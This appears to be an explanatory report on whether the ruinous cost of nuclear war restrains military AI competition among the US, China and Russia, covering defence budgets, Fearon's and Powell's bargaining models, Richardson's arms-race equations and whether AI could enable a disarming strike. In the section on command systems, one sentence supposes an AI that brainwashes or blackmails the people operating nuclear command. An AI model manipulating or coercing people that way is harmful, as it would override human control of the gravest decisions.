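# Does the Cost of Great-Power War Restrain an AI Arms Race?

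## The claim, and what counts as an AI arms race

Scholars of strategic studies, the field that examines how states threaten and use force, have long debated whether the ruin that modern war would bring restrains military competition. That debate now extends to artificial intelligence. The great powers, states able to fight a major war against any other state, are today above all the United States, China and Russia. They are building AI into weapons, targeting, intelligence, planning and command (military AI). Many officials, researchers and journalists describe this as an arms race, meaning a rapid, competitive build-up of weapons by rivals, each responding to the other.

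In its simplest form, the claim is that great powers, especially nuclear-armed ones, would each lose far more than they could gain from a war with one another. Because governments know this, the argument goes, competition in military AI will stay within bounds, however heated it looks.

"Within bounds" can mean at least three things, and people who make the argument often switch between them. The first is restraint on war, in which rivals will not fight, whether or not they race. The second is restraint on racing, in which fear of war makes rivals limit the race itself. The third is deterrence of a bid for dominance, in which no state will dare to seek a decisive advantage (a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals despite their nuclear weapons) because a rival threatens to attack any state that tries.

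Any of these can hold while another fails. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, yet they built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, so restraint on war held and restraint on racing mostly did not. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to cap their battleships and kept to the caps for more than a decade, but in 1941 Japan attacked the other two. In 1983 President Reagan announced a missile defence programme that, had it worked, might have let the United States strike without fearing retaliation. Soviet leaders protested, but no threat of attack stopped the programme and no war followed, so restraint on war held even though the bid for dominance was not deterred.

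### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the expected loss from it exceed the expected gain. The expected loss depends on how likely the loss is as well as how large. A government deciding whether to start a nuclear war faces an enormous loss that is close to certain. When it decides whether to buy another ten thousand drones, the possible loss from war is just as large, but it may believe that the purchase hardly changes the chance of war, or even lowers it. The prospect of a catastrophic war can therefore deter a government from starting one without deterring it from joining an arms race.

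The cost of war with a nuclear state depends on its second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, usually from submarines hidden at sea. According to the thesis of the nuclear revolution, a state with a secure second-strike capability cannot be conquered without unacceptable damage to the attacker.

Strategists call a situation strategically stable when rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build up arms in peacetime (arms-race stability). Crisis stability corresponds roughly to restraint on war, and arms-race stability to restraint on racing. Either kind of stability can exist without the other, as can either kind of restraint.

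A first strike can be preemptive, meant to forestall an attack that the striking state thinks is imminent, or preventive, meant to forestall a future shift in power even if the target has no plan to attack anyone. Deterring a bid for dominance depends on the threat of preventive attack. The rival would strike a project that has not yet harmed it because it believes waiting would leave it helpless.

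### Whether there is an arms race at all

The label goes back at least to 2015, when AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. The press still uses the language of racing. The Star's *The AI race* (2026), for example, presented the American and Chinese defence sectors as the race's key battlegrounds.

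Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "arms race" is the wrong label. He described AI as a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. It has uses across the whole economy and is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile. States may well race to adopt it, and the winners may gain military power from it, as industrialising Europe did in the nineteenth century. But much of that power would come through productivity and growth rather than weapons.

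Scharre's other argument is about military spending, and it uses a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace. In 1979 Wallace defined an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at once. The growth has to come from their military rivalry rather than domestic causes, and the states have to be roughly comparable in capability, with closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25. Scharre granted that the United States and China are comparable rivals whose policies depend on each other, but he could not find spending that met the test. Bloomberg Government estimated that the American military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget.

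He still worried about the competition, which he preferred to call a security dilemma, a situation in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. He also thought that talk of a race was itself harmful. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) had already argued that the real danger was the perception of a race, which could push every country to rush to deploy unsafe systems.

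Other scholars mostly share his view of AI as a whole. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition in general, chiefly because AI is a general-purpose technology. But they also agree that a technology race can include an arms race in military applications. The term can therefore still apply to AI weapons such as attack drones, where it matters most for this report.

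### The budgets of 2025 and 2026

Scharre's spending figure is out of date. In April 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, asked Congress for $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy". That request, set out in the department's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), is about 7 percent of its total budget request for 2027.

That 7 percent is not directly comparable with the 0.7 percent of 2020, because the new category is much wider. More than half of it, $53.6 billion, is for drones, and much of that money would buy things with little AI in them. A logistics network of leased sites and container platforms would get $13.5 billion, and defence against drones would get $14.4 billion. The software and control systems that let autonomous machines work together would get $4.5 billion. A narrower count includes only the lines that the department labels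 as AI. These are $46 billion for computing infrastructure, $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are secret, and $500 million for a set of showcase projects. They total $48.9 billion, which is 3.4 percent of the request and nearly ten times the dollar figure that Scharre used.

Growth is harder to measure. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the request would raise the budget of one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a single year. This roughly 240-fold increase is misleading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the request puts all the department's unmanned programmes under one heading for the first time, and the department's overview describes the drone money as a multi-year investment. ExecutiveGov's figure for drones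 and counter-drone technology together is a better guide. At more than $74 billion, it is three times the 2026 level, which is still very fast growth for one year.

But this is the Pentagon's request, and Congress looks unlikely to fund it. The department put the autonomous warfare money in a separate $350 billion package that depended on reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority (Breaking Defense, 2026). After the November midterm elections, *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) called that bill "likely off the table". President Trump renewed his call for the package days later, but *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reported no clear sign of enough Republican votes.

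The ordinary spending bills provide far less than the $54.6 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* offers $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, and MeriTalk reported $1 billion for the group in the House version. Either amount for the group would still be several times what it had in 2026.

Wallace's test applies to whole military budgets. The full American request was 42 percent larger than the 2026 budget, well within the range he counts as racing. Without the extra $350 billion package, the base request of $1.15 trillion would exceed the 2026 total of nearly $1.09 trillion by 5 or 6 percent before inflation, which is ordinary growth. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes its recommendation as the largest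 annual discretionary investment in defence in American history in real terms, but puts it at only 3.22 percent of GDP, substantially below the Cold War average. A good part of the $350 billion was unrelated to AI, including $113 billion for the defence industrial base and about $30 billion for repairing barracks and other facilities.

China's total is less certain, but its growth has been steadier. The Chinese government announced a 2026 defence budget of 1.91 trillion yuan, about $277 billion, up 7 percent. *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites outside estimates of around $340 billion for 2025, well above that year's official figure. It reports that spending rose from $86 billion in 2006 to $335 billion in 2025 after inflation, or a little over 7 percent a year. China has kept up that rate for two decades, and it is above Wallace's normal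 range but below his threshold for a race.

How much of this goes to AI is mostly guesswork. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Those with a stated value came to $535.5 million over the two years, a tiny part of the budget, and their value grew by 12.5 percent from May–December 2023 to the same months of 2024. Classified contracts are missing, so the true total is almost certainly higher, perhaps much higher. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the contract study, had earlier estimated from 2020 purchases that the Chinese military was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The later figure only adds up published awards, so the two do not show a decline. CSET also thought Chinese spending was roughly equal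 to American spending at the time, although Bloomberg Government had counted $5 billion on the American side. Such figures depend heavily on what the analyst counts as AI.

On Wallace's definition, there was still no arms race in 2026. The American government asked for spending growth on that scale but will probably not get it, and China's official budget is not growing that fast. On the looser definition, of rivals building up quickly in response to each other, the case for calling it an arms race is stronger than it was in 2021. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI-related goods and services. None were for major weapons systems, and most had small budgets and short deadlines that suggest experiments. Many were aimed at American strengths, such as requests for tools to detect US naval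 forces on and under the sea. The Pentagon justifies its showcase projects by the need to stay ahead of adversaries. It seems fair to call this an arms race in some military applications of AI, especially drones, but the evidence for rapid growth comes almost entirely from the American side.

Scharre's point about general-purpose technology has held up better than his spending figure. The largest AI item in the American request is computing infrastructure, which is not itself a weapon. In China, nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers that McFaul and his co-authors studied were firms that declared no state ownership. But if military power can come from civilian AI, a state can compete hard while spending little on anything that looks like arms, so a small military budget is poor evidence of restraint.

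### Fielding military AI and reaching superintelligence first

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating two competitions as one. In the first, armed forces try to get AI into use before their rivals do. This is already happening, and it is producing drones, targeting software and planning tools. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is part of this competition. Two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command, Vincent (2026) reported on the deadlines for it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

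The other competition is to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, AI that far exceeds them. Private companies do most of this work, so defence budgets are a poor measure of it. People also attach higher stakes to this competition because they think the winner could gain a decisive advantage, which they don't expect from better drones. Vladimir Putin described such an advantage in 2017, when he said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world".

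The claims to examine for the fielding of military AI are restraint on war, meaning that states armed with such systems will still avoid fighting each other, and restraint on racing, meaning that fear of war will lead them to agree on limits. Probasco and her co-authors recommend talks between Washington and Beijing on the responsible use of AI in military decisions, but think binding commitments unlikely. Deterrence of a bid for dominance mostly does not apply here, because a preventive war over a rival's drone purchases would do far more harm than the drones could. The exception would be a system that threatened second-strike capability. If AI made missile submarines easy to find, for example, a rival could see an ordinary procurement programme as a bid for dominance.

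Deterrence of a bid for dominance applies mainly to the competition for superintelligence. It is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which rivals sabotage any project that seeks dominance through AI. Restraint on racing also applies, since a government might slow its own project for fear of provoking an attack. The case for restraint on war is weaker here than it is with drones. It assumes that war will remain ruinous for whoever starts it, but a state with a decisive advantage could, by definition, start a war without being ruined. Anyone who relies on the cost of war to keep the peace through a race to superintelligence therefore has to assume either that no state will gain such an advantage or that the one that does will hold back for some other reason.

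## Why costly wars still happen: the bargaining model

Governments sometimes go to war even when both sides expect it to hurt them, although they could instead divide what they are disputing roughly as the war would have divided it and keep what the war would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why, and much of the later theory of war builds on his answer.

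Fearon set aside two familiar explanations for war. Leaders may be irrational, or they may enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and civilians suffer the harm. He thought both were important in practice, but he wanted to know whether rational governments that count every cost could still go to war. Cost should deter such governments about as well as it could deter any, so if even they can go to war, cost alone is not enough to keep the peace.

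### Why a deal always exists

Suppose states A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. On average, A gets *p* − *a* from fighting, and B gets 1 − *p* − *b*. A therefore prefers any share larger than *p* − *a* to war, and B prefers any division that gives A less than *p* + *b*. Both sides are better off with any division between those two points than with war, and the range is *a* + *b* wide.

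With even odds and costs of 0.2 each, war is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each side. Both therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.3 and 0.7 to war. If the costs double to 0.4 each, the range widens to between 0.1 and 0.9.

Fearon measured these costs against the value of the prize. A cost of 0.2 means damage worth a fifth of what is at stake, so the same bombed cities count for less to a government that thinks it is fighting for its survival. He also assumed that leaders don't enjoy gambling. A leader who would rather toss a coin for everything than take half for certain might fight even when a deal is available, but Fearon doubted that many leaders were like that, with Hitler as a possible exception.

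A costlier war leaves more deals that both sides prefer to fighting, which seems to help restrain war. But the states still have to find one of those deals and stick to it.

### Secrets and bluffs

Fearon's first route to war is private information combined with a reason to lie about it. If each side is certain that it would win, each values war at 0.8, and no division of a prize worth 1 can give both 0.8. More generally, the range disappears when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add to more than 1 + *a* + *b*, which is 1.4 in the example.

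Fearon's main case is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two probabilities add up to nearly 1.5, so in this simple model there would still have been a deal both sides preferred to war if the war's total costs had exceeded about half the value of the prize. Japan had better intelligence and knew its own army's quality, but it could not easily share this information because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts, and revealing the war plan might have ruined it.

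War can also happen when the two sides agree about the odds but one doesn't know how costly the other finds war. Suppose each side is equally likely to win, and measure costs as shares of the prize's value. War would cost A 0.2, and A knows only that B's cost is between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely. A could safely demand half the prize, but it does better on average by demanding 0.6, which B will resist only if its cost is below 0.1. A therefore accepts a one-in-four chance of war. If war would cost A 0.4 instead, its best demand drops to 0.5, so in this case the higher cost removes the risk of war.

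If A asked B how willing it was to fight, B would claim to be very willing whether or not it was. German leaders dismissed Russian warnings in July 1914 partly for this reason. A signal from B is believable only if sending it has drawbacks that a less determined state would not accept. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops, signing alliances and building weapons. A government that badly wants to avoid war may therefore build weapons to convince its rival that it would fight.

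Secrets may not explain most wars. Rational leaders should become less confident of victory when an opponent unexpectedly stands firm, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which they had. He suspected that leaders' limited ability to reason through a complex situation might explain more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, added that secrets explain long wars poorly, because each side soon learns from the fighting what the other can do. Secrets also explain 1939 poorly, because Britain moved towards war as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly a matter of chance.

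### Promises that nobody can enforce

In Fearon's second route, both sides know everything relevant and still fight because no authority above them can hold them to a promise, which he called a commitment problem. One version comes from the advantage of striking first. Suppose attacking first raises a state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.75, while being attacked lowers it to 0.25. If the prize is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.2, a surprise attack is worth 0.55 to either side. No division can give both sides that much, so under any peaceful deal at least one would want to attack. This happens whenever the gap between a state's chance of winning when it strikes first and its chance when its rival does is larger than the two sides' combined costs. Fearon doubted that this had ever caused a war by itself, but a smaller first-strike advantage still narrows the range of deals both sides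 would accept and makes the other problems harder to solve.

His third route is a prize that the two sides cannot divide, such as a throne. He found this the least convincing of the three, because states can usually compensate each other, trade one issue for another or take turns. Powell argued that indivisibility is also a commitment problem. In the example, tossing a coin for the throne would be worth 0.5 to each side, compared with the 0.3 each expects from war, but the loser could fight instead of accepting the result. Being first to superintelligence looks like an indivisible prize. Rivals could agree to share the benefits, but they would have to trust the winner to keep the agreement.

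The commitment problem that Fearon thought most important in practice leads to preventive war.

### When a declining state attacks

Suppose that A is rising, B is declining, and they will divide the prize once, after A's odds of winning have risen from *p* to *q*. If B fights now, it expects 1 − *p* − *b*. If it waits, A will accept nothing below *q* − *a*, so B can get at most 1 − *q* + *a*. B therefore fights now if 1 − *p* − *b* is greater than 1 − *q* + *a*, which simplifies to

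*q* − *p* > *a* + *b*.

The declining side attacks when the shift in the chance of winning exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.95, and war costs each side 0.2. The shift is 0.45 and the combined cost is 0.4, so B attacks. B gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 by fighting now, but at most 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 by waiting.

A wants to prevent this. It expects only 0.3 from a war now, so it would gladly promise B 0.3 of the prize later and keep 0.7. But once its odds of winning reach 0.95, A can expect 0.75 from fighting and will no longer settle for 0.7. Both states know in advance that the promise will become worthless, as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains. In Fearon's account, B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, even if it doesn't fear that A will attack.

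Nuclear weapons change the calculation by raising the cost of war. Suppose war would cost each side 2, or twice the value of the prize. A's probability of winning cannot rise by more than 1, so no shift in power can exceed the combined costs of 4. With an even chance of winning, B would get −1.5 by fighting now, and 0 even if it gave up the whole prize without a fight.

If sabotage costs each side perhaps 0.02, a shift in the odds of just over 0.04 is enough to make B attack. If A's odds are about to rise from 0.5 to 0.55, B gets 0.48 by attacking and at most 0.47 by waiting. If they are about to rise to 0.95, B gets at most 0.07 by waiting. But the formula overstates the value of sabotage because it treats any attack as settling the dispute, when a sabotaged rival can rebuild. The cost of sabotage also includes the risk of starting a bigger war. If that war would cost each side 2, a chance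 of escalation a little above 10 percent is enough to make B wait, even when A's odds are about to rise to 0.95.

The destructiveness that discourages states from going to war also makes it harder for them to deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening war. If war would be ruinous enough to rule out fighting, the threat is hard to believe, because the rival knows that its opponent would lose less by giving in. A threat of sabotage is easier to believe if the attacker would lose little by carrying it out, but the attacker is then also more likely to do so. A threat to attack therefore deters a bid for dominance best when the attacker would lose little and the attack is unlikely to escalate.

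A rising state that takes such a threat seriously may hold itself back. In the first example, if A could credibly stop at odds of 0.9, B could get up to 0.3 by waiting and would have no reason to attack. Fearon compared this to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make gains too. A's restraint works only if B can see that A has really stopped.

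The nuclear result also depends on how large the stakes seem. If both governments believe that ten times as much is at stake, the cost of war relative to the stakes falls from 2 to 0.2, and they are back in the first example, where B attacks. People who expect superintelligence to decide which states survive are making roughly this kind of claim.

### Powell's general version

The prize in the simple case gets divided once. In Fearon's own version, A makes a new demand in every period for ever, and B attacks if

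δ*q* − *p* > *b*(1 − δ)²,

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that the states give to the next period compared with the present one. Only B's cost appears, because A makes all the demands and always pushes B to the point where it barely prefers peace. When δ is close to 1, meaning that the states are very patient, almost any shift leads to war. This is partly an artefact of the set-up. A war that imposes a one-off cost looks cheap next to gains that last for ever.

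Powell avoided this by assuming that war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. For patient states, his condition is that the shift in the odds, multiplied by the fraction that survives the war, must exceed the fraction destroyed:

(*q* − *p*)(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war destroys 0.4 of the prize, the same total as in the first example, the shift has to exceed 0.67 for B to attack. A rise from 0.5 to 0.95 no longer leads to war, since fighting now gives B 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and waiting gives it 1 − (0.95 × 0.6) = 0.43. With that rise, B would attack only if war destroyed less than about 31 percent of the prize. Once war destroys half of it, no shift is large enough. The exact threshold depends on how the modeller counts the cost of war, so neither formula should be used to estimate the real probability of war. But in both versions, if war is costly enough, no shift in power makes preventive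 war worthwhile.

In the most general form of Powell's condition, war follows when the increase, from one period to the next, in what the rising state could secure by force is larger than what peace would save compared with fighting. The speed of a shift therefore matters as well as its size. The two sides can adjust their bargain step by step if A's rise takes twenty years, but they may not be able to if it takes a few months. Powell showed that the same condition covers first-strike advantages and disputes over strategic territory, where a concession now makes the other side stronger later.

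Leventoğlu and Slantchev pointed out in *The Armed Peace* that the theory is incomplete because it doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem that caused the war.

### Richardson's arms race

This leaves open how heavily states will arm in peacetime. If A and B both double their forces and their odds of winning a war stay even, they face the same range of deals as before and have wasted the money. If only one of them arms, its odds improve, and it can demand a larger share without going to war. So each has a reason to arm even if neither intends to fight.

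The best-known model of the build-up itself came from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist who worked on it between the world wars. Let *x* and *y* be the two states' yearly arms spending. Richardson supposed that spending changes over time as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *mx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *ny* + *h*

Each state increases its spending in response to its rival's, at a rate set by fear (*k* and *l*). The expense of its own arms (*m* and *n*) slows the increase. Standing grievances (*g* and *h*) push spending up whatever either side is spending, while negative values represent goodwill and pull it down. Spending settles at a steady level if the product of the expense terms, *mn*, is greater than the product of the fear terms, *kl*. If *kl* is greater and both sides have grievances, spending grows without limit.

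In an example with two identical states, each starts out spending $50 billion a year, and grievances add $10 billion a year. If the fear terms are 0.1 and the expense terms 0.2, each state's spending rises to about $82 billion after ten years and levels off near $100 billion. If fear is instead 0.2 and expense 0.1, each state's spending reaches about $308 billion after ten years and more than $1 trillion after twenty.

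The expense term in Richardson's equations covers the cost of weapons, not the cost of war, and dread of war enters through the fear terms. The prospect of a more terrible war could therefore speed up the race if it made each side more afraid of the other's weapons. For the danger to slow the race, governments would have to respond to it in some other way, such as by agreeing to limits, and the basic equations leave little room for that. Richardson saw them as describing what people would do if they did not stop to think. The states in them never bargain or decide whether to attack. Models of an AGI race usually replace these automatic reactions with players who choose how fast to go.

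### When armed peace costs more than war

Fearon's 1995 model has the opposite gap, because it includes the cost of fighting but not the cost of preparing to fight. Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, had already modelled two states that repeatedly choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack, and found conditions under which neither attacks. In 2006 he used this set-up to show how peace can fail without any shift in power. A state that has to deter its rival forever pays for arms every year, but it can stop paying if it fights and wins.

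For patient states, Powell's condition for at least one of them to prefer war is

*d* < *s* + (1 − *d*)*f*,

where *d* is the share of resources that war would destroy, *s* is the share of the two states' combined resources that goes on arms each year, and *f* is how much better a state's odds are when it rearms and attacks than when its rival does. If the rivals spend 5 percent of their combined income on arms and attacking brings no advantage, only a war that destroyed less than 5 percent would be worth fighting. If attacking improves the odds by 0.2, the figure rises to about 21 percent.

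President Eisenhower worried about something similar in 1953. In a letter that Powell quotes, he told his secretary of state he feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He also wondered whether the United States had a duty to start the war at the best moment it could choose, though it never did so.

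Coe (2012) argued in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* that peace sometimes leaves both sides worse off than war would. Fearon (2018) returned to the subject in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, where he treated arming as one of the burdens states bear because they have no authority above them. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) adds trade as a reason for peace. In its model, a war locks in the winner's gains and ends the need to arm, but it also cuts off trade that benefits both countries.

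The burden of armed peace depends heavily on how easy it is to attack. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) found in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that states do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can then deter attacks cheaply. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because peace is still possible but takes heavy arming to maintain. That arming may add little safety, since the economists Benmelech and Monteiro found that even sharp increases in military spending brought only modest gains in deterrence.

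Between nuclear powers, though, this route to all-out war seems unlikely, because a nuclear war would destroy far more than either side spends on arms. Even an enormously wasteful arms race could still look better than war, unless one side came to believe that striking first would spare it most of the retaliation.

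## The case that nuclear war is too costly for an AI race to pay

Fearon doubts that AI will give any government good reason to think it could attack a nuclear rival and escape most of the retaliation. He explains why in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He uses "AGI" to cover everything from current systems to superintelligence, because people have predicted that all of them would revolutionize warfare. If he is right, nuclear weapons will keep deterring the great powers from fighting each other, and the winner of the AI race will gain much less than many people expect.

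### Why wealth buys less power over a nuclear state

Before nuclear weapons, a state that wanted to destroy its enemy's cities usually had to defeat the enemy's forces first. Fearon draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons removed this step. A government losing on the battlefield can still destroy the winner's cities, so a bigger army and the economy that pays for it no longer guarantee safety.

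Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's. Without nuclear weapons it would need a great-power ally to be safe from a determined invader, but he thinks its arsenal makes it quite secure on its own. The United States has thousands more warheads but has failed to make the Kim family stop building theirs. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made a similar argument in Foreign Affairs in 2025. Winter-Levy later said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over the North.

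North Korea is a weaker example than it looks because it also has a treaty with China and enough conventional firepower to devastate Seoul. Nobody invaded it in the half-century between the end of the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. Russia may be a better example. Its economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's, but Winter-Levy sees firm limits on what the United States can make it do.

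Nuclear powers can still come into conflict. Fearon says nuclear weapons turn such conflicts from wrestling matches into auctions. A strong wrestler can throw a weaker one even if he cares less about winning. In a nuclear crisis, the weaker side can keep raising the risk of nuclear war until the other gives up, so the outcome depends at least as much on how much each side cares as on how strong it is.

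Suppose a government gets 0 if it gives in, gains *V* if its rival gives in, and loses *C* if there is a nuclear war. It does better to hold out than to give in if the risk of war is below *V*/(*V* + *C*). If each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war, a dictator who values his survival at 100 will accept a risk of up to 50 percent. A foreign government that values his removal at 1 will accept only about 1 percent. The size of the two economies matters only if it changes what the governments have to gain or lose.

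Suppose one state reaches AGI first, multiplies its economy by ten and builds excellent drone swarms. It still cannot safely invade a rival that can destroy some of its cities, and it cannot force that rival to give up anything vital. Fearon therefore sees no sudden leap in military power that would justify a panicked race or an attack on someone else's AI laboratories. His argument differs from the claim that fear of war makes states limit the race. A government that believed him would have less reason to hurry even if it did not fear war, because reaching AGI first is less valuable than it looks.

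His argument applies to little beyond the vital interests of nuclear states. He accepts that AI could help a state seize territory from a non-nuclear opponent, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. China might use AI targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, although he guesses that better surveillance and firepower would generally favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground. When two governments each raise the risk of war to make the other back down, they can also end up in the war both wanted to avoid. He names Taiwan and Kashmir among the places where governments might care enough to accept a high risk.

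### What a disarming attack would require

AI could undo all this by enabling either what strategists call a splendid first strike, which destroys or disables essentially all of a rival's nuclear weapons, or a nearly perfect defence against those that remain.

Fearon's main objection to the first is that too many things would have to go right at once. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, missile-carrying lorries, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same moment, with thousands of pieces of hardware all working as intended. If a strike had 1,000 essential steps, and each independently worked 99.9 percent of the time, the strike would succeed only 37 percent of the time. A real attacker would build in back-ups, so the true odds could be much better, but nobody would know what they were. Operators can make an air traffic system reliable by running it every day and fixing what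 fails, but an attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike on the real target. Fearon also thinks it would be very hard to tell whether an AI's simulation of one was any good.

The confidence that an attacker needs depends on the stakes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula in which a first strike is worth trying only if the value of winning exceeds

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π,

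where π is the chance that the strike succeeds, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* is the cost of mounting it. Leave out *I*, and suppose retaliation would do a hundred times as much damage as victory is worth. The attacker then needs a chance of success above 99 percent. If victory is worth as much as retaliation would destroy, anything better than even odds will do. The paper goes on to assume that a state with AGI would dominate its rivals so completely that they could not retaliate, which is the very thing Fearon disputes.

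Submarines are the hardest targets. Winter-Levy explains that seawater blocks radar, that the ocean is full of noise, and that nuclear submarines are so quiet that some have collided with each other. AI might find them by combining sonar, magnetic readings and satellite images of their wakes. But one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one could lose everything it hoped to gain. The defender could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. Fearon reports his colleague Andrew Lim's suggestion that the great powers could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai if submarines ever became easy to find at sea.

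Missile lorries seem easier for AI to find because it is good at spotting patterns in satellite images, but Lalwani points out that the defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy lorries and move the real ones at night or under cloud. Fearon notes that a commander can also choose a route by tossing a coin in private, and no amount of intelligence will predict the result.

An attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate. To prevent this, Fearon proposes physically disconnecting command systems from outside networks and protecting radio messages with printed tables of random codes. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable the command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union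 built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people inside the command system, though he suspects that nuclear weapons would not then be the world's biggest problem.

Defence is even harder. Missiles fired between the United States and Russia or China arrive in about half an hour. They travel through space at about 20 times the speed of sound, among decoys that cost far less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says that the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even if a shield stopped every missile, a state could deliver weapons in other ways. Fearon suggests that it could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near major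 ports.

### Whether AI can see everything

Much of this depends on sensor fusion, the task of combining readings from many sensors into one reliable picture. Edward Geist of RAND argued in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that no computer, however powerful, can be counted on to lift the fog of war. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's 2025 review of the book, explains Geist's two main reasons.

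One problem is that the data may be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it. To decide which readings to trust, an analyst needs a theory of where they go wrong, and more readings of equally doubtful quality will not supply one. The other problem is that the computation needed can grow much faster than the amount of data. Suppose satellites spot 40 lorries, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy, and the sightings bear on one another, so an analyst cannot judge each lorry separately. There are about a trillion possible combinations, and ten more sightings multiply that number by about a thousand. Some of the new data will rule out combinations, but a computer may not be able to work out which ones before the lorries have moved.

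Lin qualifies Geist's result in two ways. The result applies to the worst possible battlefield, and most real ones may be easier. A computer can also often find a nearly optimal answer quickly, even when finding the best one would take centuries. Both points are reasonable, but they apply better to an ordinary battle than to a disarming strike. Locating nine launchers in ten would be a great success in a conventional war, but in a nuclear war the tenth could still destroy a city. The defender also has every reason to make the battlefield as confusing as possible. Still, the theory shows only that success can't be guaranteed against every opponent. It doesn't rule out success against a careless one. Winter-Levy is unsure whether he would go as far as Geist.

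Geist also expects AI to help the side hiding. He imagines "fog-of-war machines", which Insight Turkey describes as systems that combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception to exploit an enemy's blind spots. Lin thinks the defender has another advantage, because it can test its tricks against its own forces, while the attacker has to guess what they will be.

### The case that retaliation is becoming less secure

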